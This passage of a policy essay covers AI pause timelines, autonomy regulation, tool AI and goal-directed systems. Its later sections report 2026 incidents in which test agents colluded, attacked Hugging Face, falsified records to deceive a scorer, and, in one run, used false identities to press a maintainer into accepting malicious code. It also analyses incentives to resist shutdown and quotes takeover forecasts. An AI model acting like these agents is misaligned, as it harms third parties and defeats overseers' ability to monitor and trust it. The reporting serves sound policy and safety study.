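Much of the difference between these estimates comes from what researchers measure. The eight-month figure is based on how well models predict text after their main training. Test scores also reflect better data and later rounds of training, so they tend to show faster progress. Some of the highest estimates are based on how cheaply latecomers reproduce an ability that a leader has already demonstrated. Latecomers can study the leader's product and train on its answers, so these estimates are a better measure of catching up than of how fast the leader improves.

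*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Training budgets for notable models have grown about fourfold a year, so progress that seems to come with time may come partly from bigger budgets. If so, an actor with few chips benefits less from new methods than the usual figures imply.

### How long a follower needs

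A simple calculation shows what these rates mean for a pause. Suppose a leader trains a model with C units of compute and then stops. If the compute needed to match that model halves every h months, then after t months a follower needs C × 2^(−t/h). A follower with a share s of the leader's compute can match the model when the requirement has dropped to s × C, which happens after

t = h × log₂(1/s)

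With h = 8 and a 10 per cent share, the requirement has to halve 3.32 times, which takes about 27 months.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Halving time | Follower with 10% of the compute | Follower with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| 2.83 times | 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| 6 times | 4.6 months | 15 months | 31 months |
| 60 times | 2 months | 7 months | 13 months |

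The formula's main assumption is that methods keep improving at the same rate during the pause. The leading companies do much of the research, and they need compute to test new ideas. A pause that restricted their research would slow progress, and followers would take longer than the table shows. With no progress at all, a follower with a tenth of the compute would stay behind until its compute grew tenfold. If AI systems take over more of the research and speed it up, followers will take less time than the table shows. Peter Barnett concludes that holding AI back for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research as well as on training.

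The formula also holds the follower's compute constant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If a follower starting with a 10 per cent share could increase its compute that fast while methods improved by a factor of 2.83 a year, it would catch up in about 10 months instead of 27. Restrictions on chip sales would slow the follower down.

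The table overstates how quickly followers can catch up if secrecy keeps them from knowing the leader's best methods when the pause begins, or if new methods tend to work best at large scale. Theft can make followers catch up faster than the table shows, because a follower that steals the weights needs no training run. Distillation, or training one model on another's output, also saves work. US security agencies allege that Moonshot used it to copy abilities from a closed Anthropic model, but according to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla's report describes the claim as unproven.

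Recent experience suggests that followers can catch up much faster than the formula predicts. Epoch AI estimates that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, used about 9 per cent as much training compute as OpenAI's GPT-5. At an eight-month halving time, it should have taken 28 months to catch up, but it came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capability index in less than six months. The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI calls its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative and companies can train models to do well on tests. Moonshot could also learn from the new products that leading companies kept releasing, and those releases would largely stop during a pause.

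Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect the next closest developer to need a couple of years to catch up. The first estimate fits the measured lags, and the second is close to the table's figure for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute.

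### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that trying to stop this spread is a mistake. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and the slower process of people and institutions learning to use them. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. A widely sold tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. In a 2024 survey, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

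Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to change the economy over decades, which would give societies time to adapt. They oppose non-proliferation because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. Effective non-proliferation would need unprecedented international cooperation, and a single leak could defeat it. The policy would also leave a few companies in control of the technology, so a flaw in one model could affect everyone who depends on it.

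Their alternative is to strengthen society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from misuse. A request for a persuasive email usually doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email provider can block suspicious messages no matter which model wrote them. Software companies can use AI to find and repair flaws, and DNA suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences. These measures still help even if everyone has the same models.

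The catch-up figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that no country can keep a capability to itself permanently. Their evidence of slow adoption is less reassuring about misuse, because it comes mainly from hospitals, factories and offices, and criminals do not have to satisfy a regulator or retrain a workforce. In a test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Browser makers could respond by delivering fixes faster, the kind of measure Narayanan and Kapoor favour. But AISI warns that the shrinking lag between open-weight and frontier models leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

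Resilience works best against harms that people can survive and learn from. It protects much less if a single system could escape human control and cause irreversible damage. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that possibility too speculative to justify non-proliferation, so they disagree with supporters of a pause partly about the danger itself.

### What a delay could achieve

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that AI safety research takes time and that even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference. On this view, the aim of a pause is to delay the first dangerous systems until people know how to control them.

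The further below the dangerous level a pause begins, the more time it gives. Suppose that, with current methods, a dangerous system would need k times as much compute as the paused model. A follower would then need h × log₂(k/s) months to build one, where h is the halving time in months and s is the follower's share of compute. With k = 10, a 10 per cent share and an eight-month halving time, that is about 53 months, compared with 27 if the pause began at the dangerous level. The case for pausing early is therefore stronger than it would seem from the lag of open-weight models alone. But nobody knows k, and the same uncertainties about research, theft and chip supplies apply.

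The delay helps only if people use it to make AI safer or improve their defences. Meanwhile, the restriction gets harder to maintain, because actors can match the paused model with an ever smaller share of the leader's compute. A pause that began with two governments and a few companies would have to cover many more actors as it went on.

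## Autonomy: harm without an operator

Most rules on dangerous products work through the people who make and use them. Governments punish misuse to deter it, license operators, make somebody pay compensation for harm and order manufacturers to recall faulty goods. These tools work best when a person makes each harmful decision and the product stays where its owner can find it, so autonomy weakens them, though not all at the same time.

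### Four degrees of autonomy

A rifle needs a person to fire it every time. Police can look for the shooter, and courts can usually hold that person liable. The threat of prison may deter others, and a licensing office can refuse a permit to someone with a violent record. Recall is the weakest tool because rifles last for decades and owners can hide them, but Australia bought back about 650,000 guns after a massacre in 1996.

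A landmine explodes by a fixed rule, such as when a weight presses on it. The soldier who lays it does not know who will step on it, or when. An army can train its engineers and punish those who lay mines unlawfully, but once a mine is in the ground there is no user left to deter. Liability becomes harder to establish over time, because victims can rarely prove which unit laid the mine. Recalling mines means clearing the ground by hand or machine, and people in Cambodia are still losing limbs to mines from wars that ended in the 1990s. But most mines stay where soldiers put them, so a good map helps clearance teams find them.

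A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one that broke into computers through known software flaws and weak passwords. To limit duplicates, the worm checked whether a machine already had a copy. Morris expected administrators to fake a "yes", so he made the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. Copies still piled up until machines slowed to a halt. By a rough estimate the worm reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet. Morris and a friend tried to send out instructions for stopping it, but the clogged network delayed the message until it was of little use.

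Deterrence and liability still applied to Morris as the worm's author, and a court gave him probation, community service and a fine of about $10,000. The fine was small compared with the damage, which cost some sites more than $53,000 each. Licensing operators would have achieved nothing, because the owners of the infected computers never chose to run the worm. To recall it, thousands of administrators each had to remove the worm and repair the flaws.

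A gene drive spreads in a similar way through a wild species. Normally a parent with one copy of a gene passes it to half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. Let q be the share of gene copies that lack the drive. If the copying never fails, mating is random and carriers suffer no disadvantage, an egg or sperm lacks the drive only when it comes from an animal with two normal copies, so q becomes q² in each generation. A drive that starts at 1 per cent (q = 0.99) reaches about 92 per cent after eight generations. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London tested a drive that makes female mosquitoes sterile. It spread to every mosquito in two caged populations within 7 to 11 generations, and both populations died out.

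As far as anyone knows, nobody has released an engineered gene drive in the wild. A government could license a release of gene-drive mosquitoes, but they would also spread to a neighbouring country that had refused permission. A court might identify the organisation responsible and still have no sensible way to set damages for the loss of a species. Reversing the release would require a second drive to overwrite the first, which would leave altered genes behind. Some researchers are therefore designing drives that lose a component with each generation and eventually stop spreading.

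Worms and gene drives follow a procedure their makers fixed in advance, but a driverless taxi chooses its next manoeuvre based on what its sensors detect. It has no driver to deter or license, so California licensed the company. In October 2023 a taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The state suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, and the company recalled the software in 950 cars. Both steps were much easier than collecting rifles because one company controlled the whole fleet.

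Nobody has that control over an AI agent that runs on published weights, since each copy may be on a stranger's machine. Liability is also harder to assign. In Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), a podcast interview, the host Spencer Greenberg imagines giving a language model access to his email and bank account, telling it to make money and going to bed. By morning it might have taken 20,000 actions. If some were fraudulent, Greenberg could say he never asked for fraud, and the developer could blame his vague instruction. A third company might also have written the software that connected the model to his bank.

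Greenberg's guest, Anthony Aguirre, is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI. Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that ordinary liability, which requires proof of fault, is not enough for such systems. Nobody fully understands how they work, many parties help build them, and lawsuits take years and tend to end in fines that large companies can easily afford.

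### What the landmine ban regulates

When no one operates a technology at the moment it causes harm, governments can still regulate those who make and release it. The 1997 landmine treaty does this by forbidding its members to produce, stockpile, transfer or use anti-personnel mines. It defines these as mines set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, so a mine that a soldier detonates by remote command falls outside the ban.

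Diplomats have therefore already written a rule that separates a weapon that fires automatically from a nearly identical one fired by an operator. Treaty members may use the American Claymore mine with a hand-held trigger but not with a tripwire. The rule is clear, but a soldier can break it in minutes by replacing the trigger with a tripwire.

Earlier rules, agreed in 1996, limit how long a mine can operate on its own. Nearly all anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. States that wanted to keep some mines could accept these limits more easily than a ban.

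Members of the 1997 treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The countries that have since decided to leave did so because they thought mines would help against an invasion. Most of the world banned mines even though they have no operator, and the campaigners' best argument was that mines kill civilians long after the fighting ends. A production ban also reduces the danger from mines because they are made in factories and cannot multiply, but it would not do the same for a computer worm, which copies itself and which one student can write.

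### The talks on autonomous weapons

According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), a weapon is autonomous if, once someone activates it, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It relies on its sensors and a stored description of what to attack, so the person who activated it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. Many military drones are not autonomous, because a remote pilot decides when to fire. Some autonomous weapons use no AI.

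Armed forces have moved towards such weapons gradually. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on them, compared this on the 80,000 Hours podcast to the way cars acquired cruise control, lane keeping and automatic braking. Since at least the 1980s, countries have had air defences with an automatic mode, which crews can switch on when missiles arrive too fast for people to respond. These systems have caused accidents, such as when American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But few navies would give them up, so even some governments that dislike the newer kinds of autonomous weapons would resist a ban on all autonomy in weapons.

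Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty whose members also agreed to ban blinding lasers. *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, in the German magazine Stern, reports that the 2021 review conference only sent the subject back to a group of experts. Members reaffirmed the 2019 principles that international law applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. The United States preferred a non-binding text, and Russia did not want to commit itself in advance.

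The next review conference took place in November 2026. By then the experts had agreed on elements of possible rules, but not on whether the rules would be binding. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and around 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any member could block the proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that Russian objections over procedure forced several meetings to be cancelled, and that the final negotiations ran past four in the morning.

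The compromise of 21 November gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the compromise a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the compromise a missed opportunity and pointed out that only a month earlier, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed negotiating an instrument.

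In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied his criteria for judging which weapons tolerate regulation. He found that autonomous weapons had some traits that favor regulation and others that hinder it, but concluded that states were unlikely to accept a treaty specific to these weapons in the immediate future, or to ban them before anyone used them. He gave the most weight to uncertainty about how effective the weapons would be.

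The prediction has held. No such treaty exists, and it is probably too late for a pre-emptive ban, since armies already use weapons with autonomous functions. But the prediction was fairly safe, because it covered only the near future and new weapons treaties are rare. His reason is harder to confirm. The war in Ukraine has given armies much more evidence about what drones and automated targeting can do, yet the main opponents of a treaty still oppose it. They may now be protecting weapons they know to be useful, which would fit his general theory better than the uncertainty he stressed in 2016.

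The consensus rule is another possible cause, though it did not prevent the 1995 agreement on blinding lasers, which required governments to give up little. States that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the convention, as they did for landmines after its members failed to agree on a complete ban in 1996. Campaigners proposed this for autonomous weapons in 2021. Such a treaty might attract a hundred or more countries, but probably not those with the most advanced weapons.

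### Aguirre's line between tools and autonomous systems

A simple ban on autonomy would be hard to enforce by inspection, because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can be the same aircraft with different software. Even after an attack, Anews notes, public information does not always show how much people were involved. Partly for these reasons, the main proposals for a weapons treaty are based on autonomy together with other features. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to restrict the rest.

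Aguirre proposes something similar for AI in general. He takes AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and thinks the worst dangers come from systems with high levels of all three. A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight. It is strongly general if it does many things that nobody specifically trained it for, and strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A self-driving car is autonomous but not general, while AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is intelligent but neither general nor autonomous.

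He would make the rules stricter as a system combines more of these properties. Some tiers require a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

| System | Before training | Before use |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on the risk; possibly an approved safety case |
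| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
| Above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | Forbidden until governments agree to lift the limit | Forbidden until governments agree to lift the limit |

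The scheme would allow a company to build a system with all three properties if it could guarantee the system's safety. Nobody knows how to do that, so for now this part of the scheme would work as a ban.

Liability would create similar incentives while governments wrote the detailed rules. A developer of a system strong in all three properties would face strict liability, meaning that it must pay for harm even if nobody proves it was careless. American law already applies strict liability to harm from explosives and wild animals. Companies would return to ordinary liability if they showed that their system was weak, narrow, passive or controllable, or that it used little compute. Aguirre calls this a safe harbour.

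An example with invented numbers shows the intended effect of strict liability. Suppose a company can earn $100 million from an AI system whose actions a person approves, or $150 million from one that acts alone. The supervised system causes almost no harm, while the autonomous one causes $200 million of harm on average. If victims can prove fault for only a tenth of that harm, the company pays $20 million and still earns more with the autonomous system. Under strict liability, it would pay the full $200 million and lose $50 million, so it sells the supervised system instead.

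The incentive weakens for very large disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Aguirre would also make executives personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and let judges order a company to stop dangerous work. He accepts that liability is ultimately the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks, which require licensing instead.

Aguirre would still permit "Tool AI", which people would keep under meaningful control. For him, meaningful control means that people make the important decisions and that any autonomous part has a guaranteed limit on what it can do. A guarantee should consist of a number, such as the probability of failure, and a reason to believe it, as in aviation. He compares these tools, which can still be dangerous, to a chainsaw, and the systems he wants to forbid to a pet tiger.

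### How easily a tool becomes an agent

Software can turn a passive model into an agent by running it in a loop, much as changing the trigger on a Claymore mine changes its legal status. In June 2020, it took only a few weeks for someone to connect OpenAI's language model to a command line and try to make it autonomous, according to a comment on the LessWrong forum post *AGI isn't just a technology*. Coding and research agents have dominated the market since late 2025, according to the Mozilla.ai blog post *The Future of AI is Personal*.

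Autonomy can also increase when developers are only trying to reduce errors, without anyone adding a separate component that a regulator could forbid. If a system completes each step correctly with probability r, its chance of completing n steps is rⁿ. Aguirre notes that a system therefore needs about 97 per cent reliability at each step to complete a 20-step task half the time. By the same formula, a system with 99.9 per cent reliability could complete a task of almost 700 steps half the time.

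*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, goes further and argues that engineers cannot choose to have docile tools, because training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. *Tools want to become agents* makes a different argument, about systems that only give advice. Suppose someone asks such a system for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. The AI is one of those resources, and perhaps the most capable, so the best plan may be to have the AI do the work. The person can refuse, but would be turning down the plan most likely to succeed.

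Aguirre anticipates part of this problem. His definition of strong autonomy includes systems that people can easily make autonomous, and a passive system must remain limited even after modest modification. This stops a company from selling a model as a tool and leaving customers to add the loop that makes it an agent. It also makes the rule much broader than it first appears, because a general model that writes good software and follows long instructions needs little more than that loop. Most leading models would therefore fail the test.

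He concedes that pushing hard on one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to be deliberately poor at planning, or training "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Another option is to assemble a capable system from limited parts that people can monitor. None of these designs has yet produced a general model that competes with the leading ones, so it is unclear how much capability a company would give up by using them.

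### The demand for autonomy

Buyers pay for autonomy because it saves them the time and wages of human supervisors. Greenberg made this point to Aguirre in the Clearer Thinking interview, and Aguirre agreed that the market mostly pushes towards systems that are general, intelligent and autonomous together. He thinks energy and compute costs partly counter this by encouraging companies to use smaller models for simple jobs. Otherwise he relies on governments to change the incentives. Safety standards would come first, backed by liability, with the limits on compute as a last resort. The limits apply to compute because it is easier to measure than autonomy.

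This reply is more convincing for companies than for armed forces, which seldom face lawsuits over what their weapons do in combat. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that American officers generally want people to stay in control, but that what works on the battlefield will decide the matter. He quoted Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States would respond to competitors whose machines made worse decisions but faster. Jamming adds to the pressure for autonomy, since a drone that can finish an attack by itself does not need a radio link to its pilot.

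Stock exchanges faced a similar race for speed when computers began to trade in milliseconds. They introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply. Scharre sees no good equivalent in war, where no one has the authority to make both sides stop fighting.

### What people would give up by keeping to tools

Aguirre thinks people can get almost everything they want from AI without autonomous general systems. His best evidence is AlphaFold, which solved a problem biologists had worked on for decades and used about a hundred-thousandth as much compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. He expects similar gains if doctors and physicists get powerful tools and keep directing the work themselves.

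Self-driving cars are a less encouraging example, as he acknowledges. Driving reliably takes broad knowledge of how the world works, even though it looks like a narrow task. If many valuable jobs are like driving, narrow tools will do them badly and the loss from his rule will be larger than he hopes.

Human supervision also takes time. At five seconds per action, Greenberg would need about 28 hours to check the 20,000 actions that his imagined agent took overnight. He could check a sample, or let the agent handle routine actions and approve only the important ones, but then someone has to decide in advance which actions are important. A system that waits for a person at every step is controllable because it works at that person's speed, but this also makes it less valuable.

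Aguirre admits that waiting would delay cures for some diseases and that this is a real loss. He argues that rushing is riskier because a disaster could be permanent, whereas almost everyone will still receive the benefits if people wait until they can build autonomous general systems safely. The argument is strong if the danger is as great as he believes, but people who would die before the cures arrived would gain little from waiting.

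Support for the idea seems to depend on how long it would last. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies emerging technologies, interviewed experts for a scenario built around Tool AI, and nearly all of them preferred Tool AI for the near term. A reader replied that only one of 39 people in his Effective Altruism Forum poll had voted to ban AI agents, though he noted that the question implied a permanent ban. One of the people behind the scenario answered that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution that would leave people free to build AGI later.

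The Future of Life Institute's later *Pro-Human AI Declaration* describes the aim in a way that leaves more room for agents. It states that people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" and should be able to understand and override those systems. A company could satisfy that principle with a highly autonomous agent if people could reliably stop it.

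## Goals that a system goes on pursuing by itself

Whether people can reliably stop an AI agent depends partly on what the agent does when they try. Administrators could block the Morris worm once they understood its fixed procedure, but a goal-directed system may look for another way to reach its goal when it is blocked.

### Captured intent

Captured intent is a goal that a system has taken in through instruction or training and keeps pursuing without anyone renewing it. The term is not established, and this is a working definition. It describes how a system behaves and does not imply that the system has feelings or desires.

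The most familiar source of such a goal is an instruction, such as a user telling an agent to find the cheapest flight. Training can also produce goals. Developers reward a model for outputs that score well, and the model may come to favour a high score over the work the score was supposed to measure. A third source is someone who takes over a system and gives it a new goal, for instance by planting instructions in a document an agent will read, or by stealing a model's weights and retraining it.

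The source of a goal determines how people can remove it. A user can withdraw an instruction, as long as the agent still reads the user's messages. Removing a goal formed in training takes more training, and the developer may not know the goal exists. After a takeover, the owner's instructions may have no effect.

| System | Source of the goal | What it can change when obstructed | What ends the pursuit |
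|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A person sets a temperature | Nothing | A new setting or a power cut |
| Guided missile | A crew selects a target | Its course | Impact or lack of fuel, usually within minutes |
| Corporation | Founders, owners and managers | Products, staff, location and, through lobbying, the law | Bankruptcy, or a decision by owners or a court |
| AI agent | A user's instruction and tendencies from training | Almost anything it can do through a computer | The end of its task or budget, or a shutdown, unless another agent takes up the goal |

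Captured intent is not dangerous in itself, since even a thermostat fits the definition. If someone opens a window, the thermostat keeps the heating on, but it cannot close the window or stop anyone from changing the setting. A guided missile can respond to obstruction, but only by steering. The danger grows with the range of things a system can do and the time it has to do them.

A corporation is a weaker example of a system that pursues a goal by itself. It can pursue profit for a century while its entire staff changes several times, but its owners and managers keep renewing the goal, and it needs people to carry out its decisions. An AI agent can pursue a goal without people, as a thermostat does, and it can use some of the many methods available to a corporation.

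### From a goal to resistance

The argument that such systems may resist control begins with a system that plans towards a goal. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and more time in operation. If its goal differs from the one people intended, the system may therefore work against limits placed on it. Other hazards do not resist regulation in this way. Carlsmith's version of the argument concerns highly capable systems that can plan and understand what they could do with power over people.

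The argument requires only that a system plan towards something for hours or days, and companies train agents to do this because customers will pay for it. The best objection to the claim about planning is that today's models may have no stable goals. They learned to continue text written by people, so an apparent goal may be a role that the prompt evokes, and a different prompt would evoke a different one. An agent's run also normally ends with its task. These are good reasons to doubt that current models have secret lifelong ambitions, but the argument does not assume that they do.

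A simple model explains why a system might resist limits even if it places no value on its own survival. Suppose completing a task is worth V to the system. Its chance of success is p if it respects a limit and q if it gets round the limit, and it gives the limit itself a weight of w. It gets round the limit when

(q − p) × V > w

This example uses invented values of V = 100 and w = 10. An agent with an easy task might have a 90 per cent chance of success if it follows the rules and 95 per cent if it breaks them. Breaking them gains it 5, which is less than w, so it obeys. If the task is impossible within the rules but has a 20 per cent chance of success outside them, breaking them gains 20, which is more than w, so the same agent breaks them. Shutdown is an extreme limit because it reduces the chance of success to zero.

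Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, showed in 2016 that this reasoning can fail if a system is unsure what people want. Suppose an action has a 60 per cent chance of benefiting the user by 10 units and a 40 per cent chance of harming the user by 10 units. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the system first lets the user decide whether to switch it off, and the user always judges correctly, the user will prevent the action when it would be harmful, and the expected value rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6. A system trying to benefit the user would therefore not disable its off switch.

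If the user is wrong a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is less than 2 once e exceeds 0.4. A system that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting, however well the user judges. The result is a serious objection to the idea that every capable system will resist shutdown, but it depends on the system remaining uncertain and having good reason to trust people's judgement. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee either condition in a powerful model.

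There is better evidence that systems sometimes pursue unintended goals. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. The count does not show how common such incidents are, because it leaves out the many runs that went well. The best objection is that developers can find and correct these faults, as engineers do with other products, and that models have become better at understanding what people mean. But developers can correct a fault only if someone notices it, which is harder if the system has hidden what it did.

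*Converging Risks* (2026), from the think tank Federation of American Scientists, treats risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. The threat is usually a person or state, and the vulnerability is a weakness that lets the threat do harm. With highly autonomous AI, weak oversight could turn the system itself into a threat, which changes the regulator's task. The paper presents this as one of three views of AI. The others are that AI is overhyped and that it is a normal technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor think.

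Corporations are the strongest counterexample to the claim that goal-directed systems cannot be regulated by ordinary means. They plan, accumulate resources and fight rules that reduce their profits. For decades, tobacco companies disputed the evidence that smoking is harmful. Yet governments tax corporations, inspect them and sometimes close them down.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) reply in *Law-Following AI* that the law regulates corporations by regulating the people who act for them. An accountant can report a fraud, and a director may fear prison. An AI agent has no such fear unless its designers build in something equivalent. The comparison with corporations works best while agents run on a company's own servers, where a court can still order a shutdown.

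A goal-directed AI system could itself look for gaps in the controls on it, and arresting its owner might not stop it. Other hazards are not entirely passive either. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, but they do not plan. Smugglers look for gaps in export controls, but their operation usually collapses when the police arrest them.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers 7 to 13 July. For the investigation, two METR employees and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts of the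 agents' actions and written reasoning.

The test, called ExploitGym, gave each agent a program with a known flaw. The agent had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof of success. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs could not be exploited in the required way, so many agents unknowingly received impossible tasks. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

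Roughly 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its filters against hacking switched off for the test.

Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to derive the correct answer to any of the tasks. They could have got perfect scores by submitting those answers. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they had found the answers, so they began a large joint effort to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about how the scorer worked.

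The investigators used AI to classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Stated reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
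| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The assignments show that a goal need not come from a person. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. That coordinator had inherited notes from an earlier agent that had the same task and was running out of its test budget, so the project could continue after the agent that began it had finished. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which may explain why they accepted each other's requests so readily.

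OpenAI had interrupted similar behaviour days earlier. After agents caused an outage on 4 July, it paused some tests, worked on the underlying security weakness and erased the agents' messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and within a day new agents were communicating again. OpenAI has said agents had also used unauthorised message boards during training since May. The behaviour may therefore have come from training, but the investigators did not examine this.

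Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their assigned task. One acknowledged this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An automated search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. A few agents held back. One refused to join the attack, and another objected to a plan to email a researcher for access to data. The agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea.

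### A high score or survival

Many of the agents volunteered for experiments that could end their runs or make their own tasks impossible to complete, because the results might help the others. Agents whose main goal was to stay in operation should have avoided such risks. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated before agreeing to such an experiment, then wrote "Sacrifice rational." Some volunteers had little to lose, since they were nearly out of budget or believed they had already ruined their chances of a good score.

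This is evidence against a general drive for self-preservation, but it supports the argument about resources. Agents pursued login details, internet access and more information because these might help them get a passing score. They also protected their continued operation when that seemed useful and gave it up otherwise. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a system will accept limits because it lacks a drive for self-preservation. Shutting down one agent also achieves little if others are pursuing the same goal and have its notes.

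OpenAI had instructed each agent to use only the specified flaw, so agents that passed by cheating were not doing what it had asked. The models may have learned to pursue high scores because training had rewarded them for it. Alternatively, the agents may have misjudged which part of the instruction mattered most once the task proved impossible. METR's evidence cannot show which explanation is right, because the investigators had no access to the training process and could not run the internal model themselves.

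In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, compares the incident with the cheating by single agents that researchers knew of six months earlier, and calls it "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within six months, leading agents will probably be able to run a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. One reader suggested a simpler interpretation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task and that communicating or deceiving the scorer helped them do it.

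The two interpretations are closer than they seem, because in the argument from goals to resistance, too, harmful behaviour can arise from an ordinary task without any hostile motive. The simpler interpretation is more reassuring because the danger would end when the task does. Cotra's forecast requires agents to hide from people for much longer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that these agents were trying to do this. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions, but these were small attempts to deceive the scorer.

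The scale of the incident is well established, but METR's percentages describing motives are less certain. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack, and they did not have time to check the table of motives carefully. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though METR says no important removal went undisclosed.

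### Britain's 122 test runs

AISI discovered a smaller incident in its own tests on 28 July. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge, using seven models and two simulated computer networks. The agents had live internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations.

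| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI shut down all the runs within an hour of the security alert.

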